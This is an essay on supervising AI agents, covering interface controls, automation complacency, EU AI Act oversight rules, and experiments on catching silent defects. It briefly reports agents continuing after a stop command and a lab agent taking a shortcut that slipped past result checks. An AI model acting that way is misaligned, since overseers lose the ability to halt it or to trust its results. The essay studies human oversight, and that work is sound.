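# Keeping People Engaged While They Supervise AI Agents: Oversight as a Problem of Interface Design

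## Supervising an agent instead of doing the task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little direction. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent may search the web, open files, run code and send a message before it reports back, and each step depends on what the previous one found. Researchers have no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the word to any AI system with tools for taking actions. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also required a workflow of several steps when selecting the 22 systems it examined. Both definitions include coding agents such as Claude Code, which edit and run software, and browser agents such as OpenAI's Operator,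 which click through websites.

Whoever hands a task to an agent becomes its supervisor and is answerable for its work, both while it runs and when it finishes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, so the supervisor was answerable for some forty actions, most of which the agent had chosen. These proportions rely on a model's classification of the decisions, and they may well differ in other work because Claude Code is mainly for coding.

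In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's older five-stage account of how people run autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Unlike Sheridan, the developers separated monitoring from waiting, when they left the agent running and turned to another task or to YouTube. They also treated the review of finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had included it in monitoring. The supervisor is reliably present at the start and end but pays attention intermittently in between.

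### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a finance manager gives an agent 200 supplier invoices and access to the company's purchase orders, its supplier register and its bank's payment page. The agent has to reconcile the invoices, matching each one against what the company ordered and received, and pay the 60 that are due this week. One of those 60, invoice 137, comes from a packaging supplier the company has used for years. The goods arrived and the amount, €18,400, agrees with the order. But a fraudster has broken into the supplier's email and changed the account number at the foot of the invoice.

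The agent copies the account number from the invoice and sends the money. Its checks cover only goods and amounts, and invoice 137 passes all of them. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. The supplier's true account number is in the register, and anyone who compared the two numbers would see the difference in seconds.

### The parts of a supervision interface

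Most agent products offer some version of the same few parts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that has nearly all of them. The *plan* is a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent starts. A *live view* shows the browser as the agent works in it. A *permission prompt* is a request to approve or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The user can *stop* the agent at any point, or use *takeover* to operate the browser directly and then hand it back. In the paper's example, an employee booking a shuttle corrects the pick-up point in the plan, takes over the browser to choose another seat, approves the booking and afterwards checks it by reviewing the agent's actions.

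Reviewing an agent's past actions requires a *trace*, the record of its steps, reasoning text, tool use and screenshots. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes the trace in Manus, a general-purpose agent, where a log of every action links to screen states and a dial replays the run. Feng and colleagues point out two weaknesses of traces. The reasoning text may not reflect the process that produced the action, and the level of detail is hard to set because too little hides errors and too much overwhelms the reader. *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for long runs, addresses the second weakness by showing the agent's activity at four levels of detail.

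*Undo* reverses an action and is the least dependable part. Feng and colleagues note that even stopping an agent raises the questions of whether it should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to roll back what it has just done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. A payment to a fraudster is nearly irreversible too.

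Each part gives the finance manager a different chance with invoice 137.

| Part | What the manager could do about invoice 137 |
|---|---|
| Plan | Notice the step "take payment details from the invoice" and change it to "from the supplier register" |
| Permission prompt | Compare the account number in the request with the register before approving |
| Live view | Spot an unfamiliar number during the few seconds that the payment form is open |
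| Trace | Find the step where the agent copied the number, during the run or after it |
| Stop, takeover | Halt the run or correct the form, once something has raised suspicion |
| Undo | Ask the bank to recall the money, with success depending on speed |

The plan is the easiest place to catch the problem, because one edit protects all sixty payments and the manager doesn't need to know that any invoice is false. But she has to think of the risk beforehand. The prompt and the live view show her the wrong number without the right one to compare it with. Stop, takeover and undo don't themselves reveal the problem.

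### How developers supervise in practice

People who have these controls may not use them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for seven years or more, and twelve used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

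The developers described four forms of oversight work. In *a priori control*, they set limits before delegating anything, such as a list of things the agent may never delete or a standing file of project instructions. In *co-planning*, they drafted a plan with the agent and cut the task into pieces small enough to test. *Real-time monitoring* meant reading the log or the reasoning text during the run and stepping in if needed. *Post hoc review* meant reading the finished code, running tests and asking for corrections. The interviewers had asked what people do before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that the scheme is tidy partly because of those questions.

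Monitoring is the form of oversight that people neglect. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening did not always help either. One developer found that a redirected agent rarely got back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

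Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skip monitoring mainly because the tasks are small. On production software, the developers mostly delegated jobs that took the agent a minute or less, which leaves little to watch. If that is the reason, skipping the monitoring may be harmless on a small job but do a good deal of harm on a run of 200 invoices. The interviews can't confirm this explanation because few participants delegated anything long.

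Park and colleagues also coded online discussions among developers, and in their first 30 threads they found 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring, though what people write about is only a rough guide to what they do. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users switch off step-by-step approval more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. It may be, but a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors passed without one.

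Because the developers monitored the agent so little, they had to rely mostly on review, which they found hard. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and after every correction they had to reread the whole result in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to cope, none of which would catch invoice 137.

- They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and checked the plan in place of the work. A manager with this habit reads "verify supplier details" and assumes that the agent verified the account number.
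- They took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. In the invoice run, sixty payments marked "matched" would have the same effect.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and outputs for anything odd. On invoice 137 the supplier's name and the amount are both right.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that the developer had not known a month earlier. A manager new to the company has no idea where the packaging supplier banks.

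Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who have more material than they can read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the same findings as a sign that supervisors are losing control, although Passi is an author of both papers. Both interpretations can be right, because a shortcut's reliability depends on how closely the thing checked is related to what can go wrong. A test that compares account numbers with the register would catch invoice 137 every time, making it more reliable than a tired reader. Checking the plan is less reliable, since the plan records only what the agent was going to do.

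### The ironies of automation

Most of these difficulties are older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on to watch and to step in when something went wrong. The title refers to several ways automation works against its own purpose.

A designer who sees the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called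 "an impossible task".

Operators step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but automation has taken away their practice. Bainbridge suspected that the systems of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run the plant by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also lack knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. The most successful systems hardly ever need a person to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

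Bainbridge's argument about sudden takeover is weaker for much agent work. A plant or an aircraft keeps running while the operator works out what is wrong, but an invoice run can usually wait an hour with little harm, and Bainbridge herself observed that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her argument about skill is no weaker, because a finance manager who reconciled invoices by hand for ten years might recognise a strange account number, while a successor who has only ever supervised the agent probably would not. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents in general wears down the abilities that oversight needs, though theirs is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older automation. Experimenters have also tested directly whether automation weakens a supervisor's awareness.

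### Five terms from human-factors research

Research on people and automation has a vocabulary for the ways in which supervision fails, and the terms are easy to confuse.

*Vigilance* is sustained attention to a source where important events are rare and unpredictable. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain it for only about half an hour. A manager who studies each payment in the live view at nine o'clock may be looking at them without absorbing the details by ten.

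*Situation awareness* means perceiving and understanding what matters in one's surroundings at a given moment. The manager has it if, halfway through the run, she can say which invoices the agent has paid and where it is getting the account numbers.

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little, so that failures go unnoticed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the tendency, reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. A supervisor can be wide awake and still complacent. For example, after eleven monthly runs without an error, the manager might open only the summary of the twelfth.

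*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a system suggests and stop looking for other evidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it among doctors and says it is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Here the manager does open invoice 137 and half-notices an unfamiliar account number, but she sees the agent's "matched" label beside it and moves on.

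The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty of stepping in after passive supervision. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes operators who struggle to find the cause and choose a response when the automation fails. Three weeks after the run, the packaging supplier calls to ask where its money is. The manager, who never followed the run, now has to work out what the agent did with invoice 137, how many other account numbers it copied from invoices, and whether the bank can still recover any of the money.

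## The difference between having access and being engaged

The finance manager had enough controls to save the €18,400. She had *access*, which is the ability to see what an agent does and to approve, stop or change it, whether or not she uses that ability. *Cognitive engagement* means thinking about the substance of the agent's work in a way that could reveal an error. A supervisor needs both for *effective oversight*, which means finding and correcting consequential errors in time.

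Companies that sell agents sometimes write as if having access to an agent were enough to control it. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, treat this passage as typical of how the industry thinks about oversight. The industry reasons that a person controls a system if they can see it and stop it. Stated in full, this argument needs five premises.

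1. The supervisor can see what the agent is doing.
2. She can stop it or change what it does.
3. She is paying attention when something goes wrong.
4. She recognises the error when she sees it.
5. She then acts, and acts in time.

An interface can supply the first two, which together amount to access. The other three also depend on the person, and the short version of the argument leaves them out.

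### Which premises hold

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the main purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person would need to achieve it. They identify four necessary conditions.

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to tell what to do and when.
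- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her mind on the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

The safest of the five premises is that the supervisor can stop the agent, because most products have a stop button. But this premise can still be false. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a button that malfunctions or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections, and agents sometimes continue after a stop command. The supervisor can also lose causal power through lack of time, since a person may be unable to press an override button that is available only for a split second.

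The premise about seeing is weaker than it looks, because a supervisor may be able to open a record that she cannot realistically read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Auditing the answer would have meant reading a 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh therefore split what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into two components. *Knowledge* covers what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, while *observation* means seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps. Their other two components are *control*, such as limits on the agent's tools and data, and *intervention*, which includes pausing, redirecting and rolling back. Intervention depends on the other three, since a supervisor needs to be able to tell when to pause the agent.

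Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed had mostly provided for intervention, and to some extent for control, but had neglected knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what a supervisor can miss by looking only at the result. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers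 found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

The premise about attention often fails, as it did with the developers who ignored their agents' reasoning text. Sterz and colleagues don't treat inattention as a moral failing. In their sense of the term, even a conscientious person lacks self-control if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and her oversight is then ineffective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating.

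Overseers can have the wrong intentions without meaning harm. If the finance manager's boss judges her on paying suppliers on time, every payment she holds back counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must also guard against unfair selection. They add that making overseers accountable can help or hurt. It may keep them alert, but someone who must file a report after every override may decide to let a doubtful result through.

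According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A supervisor without epistemic access therefore isn't morally responsible for the agent's mistake, whatever her job description. Passi and Singh point out that organisations can use such people as "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. People seem to notice when they are in this position. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

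### What the law requires

Legislators have relied on human oversight too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would very likely be covered, and one that pays suppliers probably would not. The article obliges providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

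- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider has to make these things possible, but the overseer has no duty to do them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system has to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include a test of whether overseers catch errors, although a court could consider this under the general requirement that oversight be effective.

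Sterz and colleagues find that the last two items supply causal power and the first and third supply epistemic access, but that almost nothing in the article corresponds to fitting intentions. They also note that the list mentions the system's output but never its input, which is where the fraud on invoice 137 was.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 14 is in section 2. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. The postponement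 leaves time for technical standards explaining how providers can comply. Sterz and colleagues had warned that Article 14 would give the standards bodies little guidance, since its requirements range from a stop button, which is concrete, to a proper understanding of the system's limits, which is vague.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. In Green's view, such policies do harm because they create a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt faulty systems, and shift the blame from vendors and agencies to the junior staff who operate those systems. Green would instead require a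 government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

The objection applies most clearly to the item on automation bias, because being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily mean anyone can resist it. But Green was writing before the current generation of agents, about algorithms that advise officials, such as risk scores for judges. Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed, and cite cases where operators caught a system's errors. The disagreement is partly about whether people are unable to oversee these systems at all or can do so only under certain conditions. Experiments can help settle this if they measure the right thing.

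### Activity, attention and evaluation

A supervisor's *activity* is what she visibly does, such as scrolling, clicking, running tests and sending messages. Her *attention* is where her eyes and mind are directed. *Evaluation* is judging the work against something that must be true if the work is correct. On invoice 137, opening the payment record is activity and reading the account number is attention. Evaluation begins when she asks whether the number is the supplier's and checks the register.

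People can interact with an agent for a long time without evaluating its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users before running a larger experiment. One described long sessions with a coding agent in which they mostly replied "yes" or "no" or complained that something hadn't worked. During these sessions, the participant said, you don't care what the agent is doing as long as it reaches the end goal.

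Evaluation depends on knowing what to look for. In the fruit-fly laboratory, one task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first plotted the left and right front legs, which must alternate when a fly walks. If the lines didn't alternate, something earlier in the analysis was wrong. But this check doesn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and if an agent confuses them, every label shifts by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

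Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, separated attention from evaluation in a series of driving experiments with 106 people. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers on a Swedish test track supervised a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. After 30 uneventful minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about three seconds ahead. The supervised car neither braked nor warned the driver. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

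These drivers had almost everything that a designer concerned with attention would provide. Reminders kept their eyes on the road. The experimenters had told them that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and that they should intervene whenever necessary. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the same 76 people and found that those who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no differently from those who didn't. Among the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They saw the object but didn't understand that they had to deal with it themselves.

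Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, they gave this rating afterward, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say she trusted the car. The experiment shows that looking at the road isn't enough, not that it makes no difference, since about 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the preceding half-hour. Drivers also had three seconds to respond, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work usually has minutes or hours.

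### Seventy-one silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues studied that less hurried kind of supervision. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks in Python. The participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description. Before submitting the code, they had to run automatic checks and pass them. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

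The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Of each participant's six tasks, two had correct code, two had code with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and two had code with a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had done, and then did a second round of three. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

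One task resembled the finance manager's work. The agent had to add up a gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but its code left out refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

With one missing recording, the experiment yielded 71 silent-defect cases. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each one to find where the oversight broke down.

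| What the participant did | Cases | What happened in the cases that stopped before this step |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 6 relied on the compulsory tests |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
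| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence in front of them and misread it |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 tried and failed to repair the code |

Participants resolved two more defects outside this sequence, at least one by reading the code directly. This brought the total to 28 out of 71, or 39%.

Participants did some additional checking in 92% of the cases, so very few of the failures were due to inactivity. Over half of the 43 misses came from checks that were too general to reveal anything. One participant ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed that the solution was correct. Another pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to evaluate its own work. By contrast, a third noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, tried it, and saw the code fail.

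In nine cases the participant had already produced the decisive evidence and still did not end up with working code, so showing them the right evidence would not have been enough. Similarly, a manager supervising the invoice run might have both account numbers on the screen and mistake the difference for a formatting quirk, or notice the fraud but correct the wrong record.

The 39% is not a general rate at which people catch agents' mistakes. Success varied from one case in 12 on a timetabling task to nine in 12 on the billing task, so a different selection of defects would have given a different figure. The participants also met defects far more often than they would with a good agent, which probably made them more suspicious, but at least one put in less effort because little was at stake. The spread between tasks suggests that Green's objection is too sweeping if it means that people can't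 oversee automated work at all, but the spread also supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular task.

### Skill, practice and warnings

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend agrees with Bainbridge's argument that supervising a task takes knowledge of how to do it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people can apparently get practice at delegating without getting better at judging the results.

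The share of silent defects that participants resolved also rose, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The main change was that they recognised more defects, 54% compared with 31%. They didn't check more often, because they were already doing extra checks in over nine cases out of ten. Seeing their first results may have taught them what sort of error to expect. One participant who had failed a task that seemed fine concluded that the problems might contain a trap. But participants also had more practice by the second round, and the design can't separate the two explanations.

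The visible failures were much easier to deal with, as one would expect, because the checks fail, a comment names the fault, and nobody can hand in the work until the checks pass. Dissanayake and colleagues asked whether these failures made people more alert on later tasks. Overall they did not, since participants caught about 39% of silent defects before meeting a visible failure and 40% afterwards. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

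If this result is real, a single success was enough to restore the old habits. An occasional obvious mistake would then probably not keep supervisors careful, since a good agent follows almost every mistake with a long run of successes. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were harder than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers call it only suggestive.

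### What different measures of engagement can show

A company may want a real-time signal of whether its supervisors are engaged. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded nearly every candidate signal, and most were poor indicators.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, and seeing their own failures after the first round barely reduced it. A supervisor's confidence that the invoices are correct is therefore weak evidence that they are.

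Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Participants rated themselves an average of 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught only one of the two defects, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings helped track changes within one person, but someone who habitually gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones. Participants also rated themselves after finishing, so having just found a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

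Stated intentions are a further step away from behaviour. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 people, mostly computer science students, judged an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they said how they would use the system for a similar task in future. In 230 of 392 trials they chose to use it and verify the output independently, and this was the most common choice even at the highest level of trust. So people can trust a system and still plan to check it. But nobody had to carry out the verification, and the developers who skipped monitoring might well have given the same answer.

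Time on task looks more promising. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the problem and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of this gap is probably the time people spent repairing the defects they found. No number of minutes indicates good oversight in general, either. The billing task took the least time on average, about six minutes, and had the highest success rate, while people spent nearly nine minutes on the timetabling task and almost all of them missed the defect. Very short reviews may still be worth flagging, since nobody can evaluate 60 payments in ten seconds.

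When participants resolved a defect, they had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. Typing rate and the distance the cursor travelled did not distinguish the two outcomes. This fits the idea that people stop typing when they read and reason, but they also stop typing to look at their phones, so software that counted pauses as engagement would sometimes count distracted people as engaged. Counts of activity, such as how often Claude Code users interrupt their agents, can confuse busyness with engagement, and the share of permission prompts that someone approves is also an ambiguous measure of engagement.

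Eye tracking gave contradictory results. Across all the silent-defect cases, participants who resolved the defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute. But the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute in the case where they caught it. Eye tracking can show that a supervisor never looked at an account number, and therefore didn't check it on screen, but if she did look, it can't show that she understood what she saw, as the drivers demonstrated.

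Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch were even weaker signals. None of them reliably distinguished correct code from defective code, or caught defects from missed ones. Physiological arousal fell gradually during the session, probably because people were getting used to the laboratory. The researchers averaged the measures over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone found a defect, but these results don't justify fitting supervisors with sensors.

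The most direct measure is to plant errors and count how many people find and fix. This tests oversight itself, while the other measures test things that may accompany it. But the result holds only for errors like the planted ones, and the count doesn't explain why people missed an error. To find out, Dissanayake and colleagues had to read 216 messages to the agent, as well as the tests participants had written, and decide whether each check could have revealed the defect. Two coders working separately on a sample agreed 75% of the time. Even with a complete record of what someone did, it can be hard to tell whether they were evaluating the work.

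## Whether saving effort must cost engagement

People hand work to agents to save effort. Some researchers suspect that saving effort weakens supervision, because the less an agent requires of its supervisor, the less she thinks about its work. If they are right, no interface could save her effort without making her less engaged. The argument has three premises.

1. When automation works reliably, people check it less.
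2. When people take less part in a task, they know less about how it stands and recover worse if the automation fails.
3. When people practise a task less, they lose the skill they need to supervise it.

Researchers have tested all three, and each seems to hold under narrower conditions than the argument needs.

### Reliable automation and checking

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

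After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had variable reliability. This shows that people check less once a routine has become predictable. It supports the premise less directly than it appears to, because some of the constant routines were poor. The result therefore doesn't show that people check a good routine less than a bad one.

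In another version of the experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Similarly, data from a simulated air traffic control task did not support the researchers' expectation that a computer aid would make people less alert and worse at spotting the conflicts it missed. Reliability therefore seems to do harm mostly when something else competes for the supervisor's attention. Most people who use agents are in this situation, including the developers in the earlier interviews, who started another task while the agent worked, and the finance manager, who has a department to run.

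Telling supervisors about the problem probably won't fix it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Working in a team doesn't remove the bias either.

Reduced checking is also not necessarily a failure, because the participants in the flight simulator had two other jobs and had to take attention away from them to check the routine. Someone who checks a dependable agent less often than an erratic one may be dividing her time sensibly. That depends on how much attention the checks take from her other work and what they would catch, which the experiment did not set out to measure.

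### Involvement, awareness and recovery

If the finance manager's agent breaks down halfway through the run, she will have to finish the payments by hand. If she doesn't know which invoices it has already paid, she will be slow and may pay some suppliers twice. In the 1990s, researchers studied a similar problem by giving a navigation task to an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then making it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

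A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Its main conclusion was that more automation improves performance while the automation works and makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who carried out the analysis, summarise and defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

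"More automation" here can mean that a system takes over later stages of a task, or that it takes over more of the work within a stage. The analysis distinguished four stages. In the invoice run, the agent could gather information (pull up the invoice and the supplier's entry in the register), analyse it (point out that the account numbers differ), choose an action (decide to pay) and carry it out (send the money).

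| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These correlations can run from −1 to +1. They measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell with more automation, but not by how much. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment, using only statistically significant differences. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which 30 people shared a control task with a computer in various ways.

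The most useful finding for designers is that people tended to perform worse after a breakdown when automation had gone beyond analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation was −0.90, but only six experiments included automation that chose actions, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the exact figure deserves little weight. A plausible explanation is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose the action themselves, but not when they are given a decision.

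*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found something similar with 12 professional pilots. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also tracked the target more accurately with either form of automation than when they did everything by hand, so they could keep the final decision and still get some of the benefit of automation.

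Most agents are well past this line, because they choose actions and carry them out. But the Claude Code users described earlier still made most of the planning decisions, and the meta-analysis can't show whether making those decisions protects awareness as choosing each action seems to.

### The dispute over realistic work

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, mostly doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators. Crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator at different levels of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that they handled failures worse. Workload also did not fall in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

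Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the lumberjack effect concerns cases where the aid itself disappears or gives bad advice. The automation helped operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief equipment, and it kept working normally when a valve failed. It is hardly surprising that a working aid does not harm people's ability to deal with a broken valve.

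They had other objections too. The measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance to compare with performance under failure, and it had eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a difference. When the operators rated their own experience of being out of the loop, their answers did fit the trade-off.

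The objection about the valve seems to me decisive for one reading of the study and irrelevant to another.

So the study offers little evidence about what happens when an agent makes a mistake, as it did with invoice 137. But much of a supervisor's work is dealing with trouble the agent did not cause, such as a bank's website going down during the run. For that kind of trouble, the nuclear crews are evidence that a capable aid can leave people better informed.

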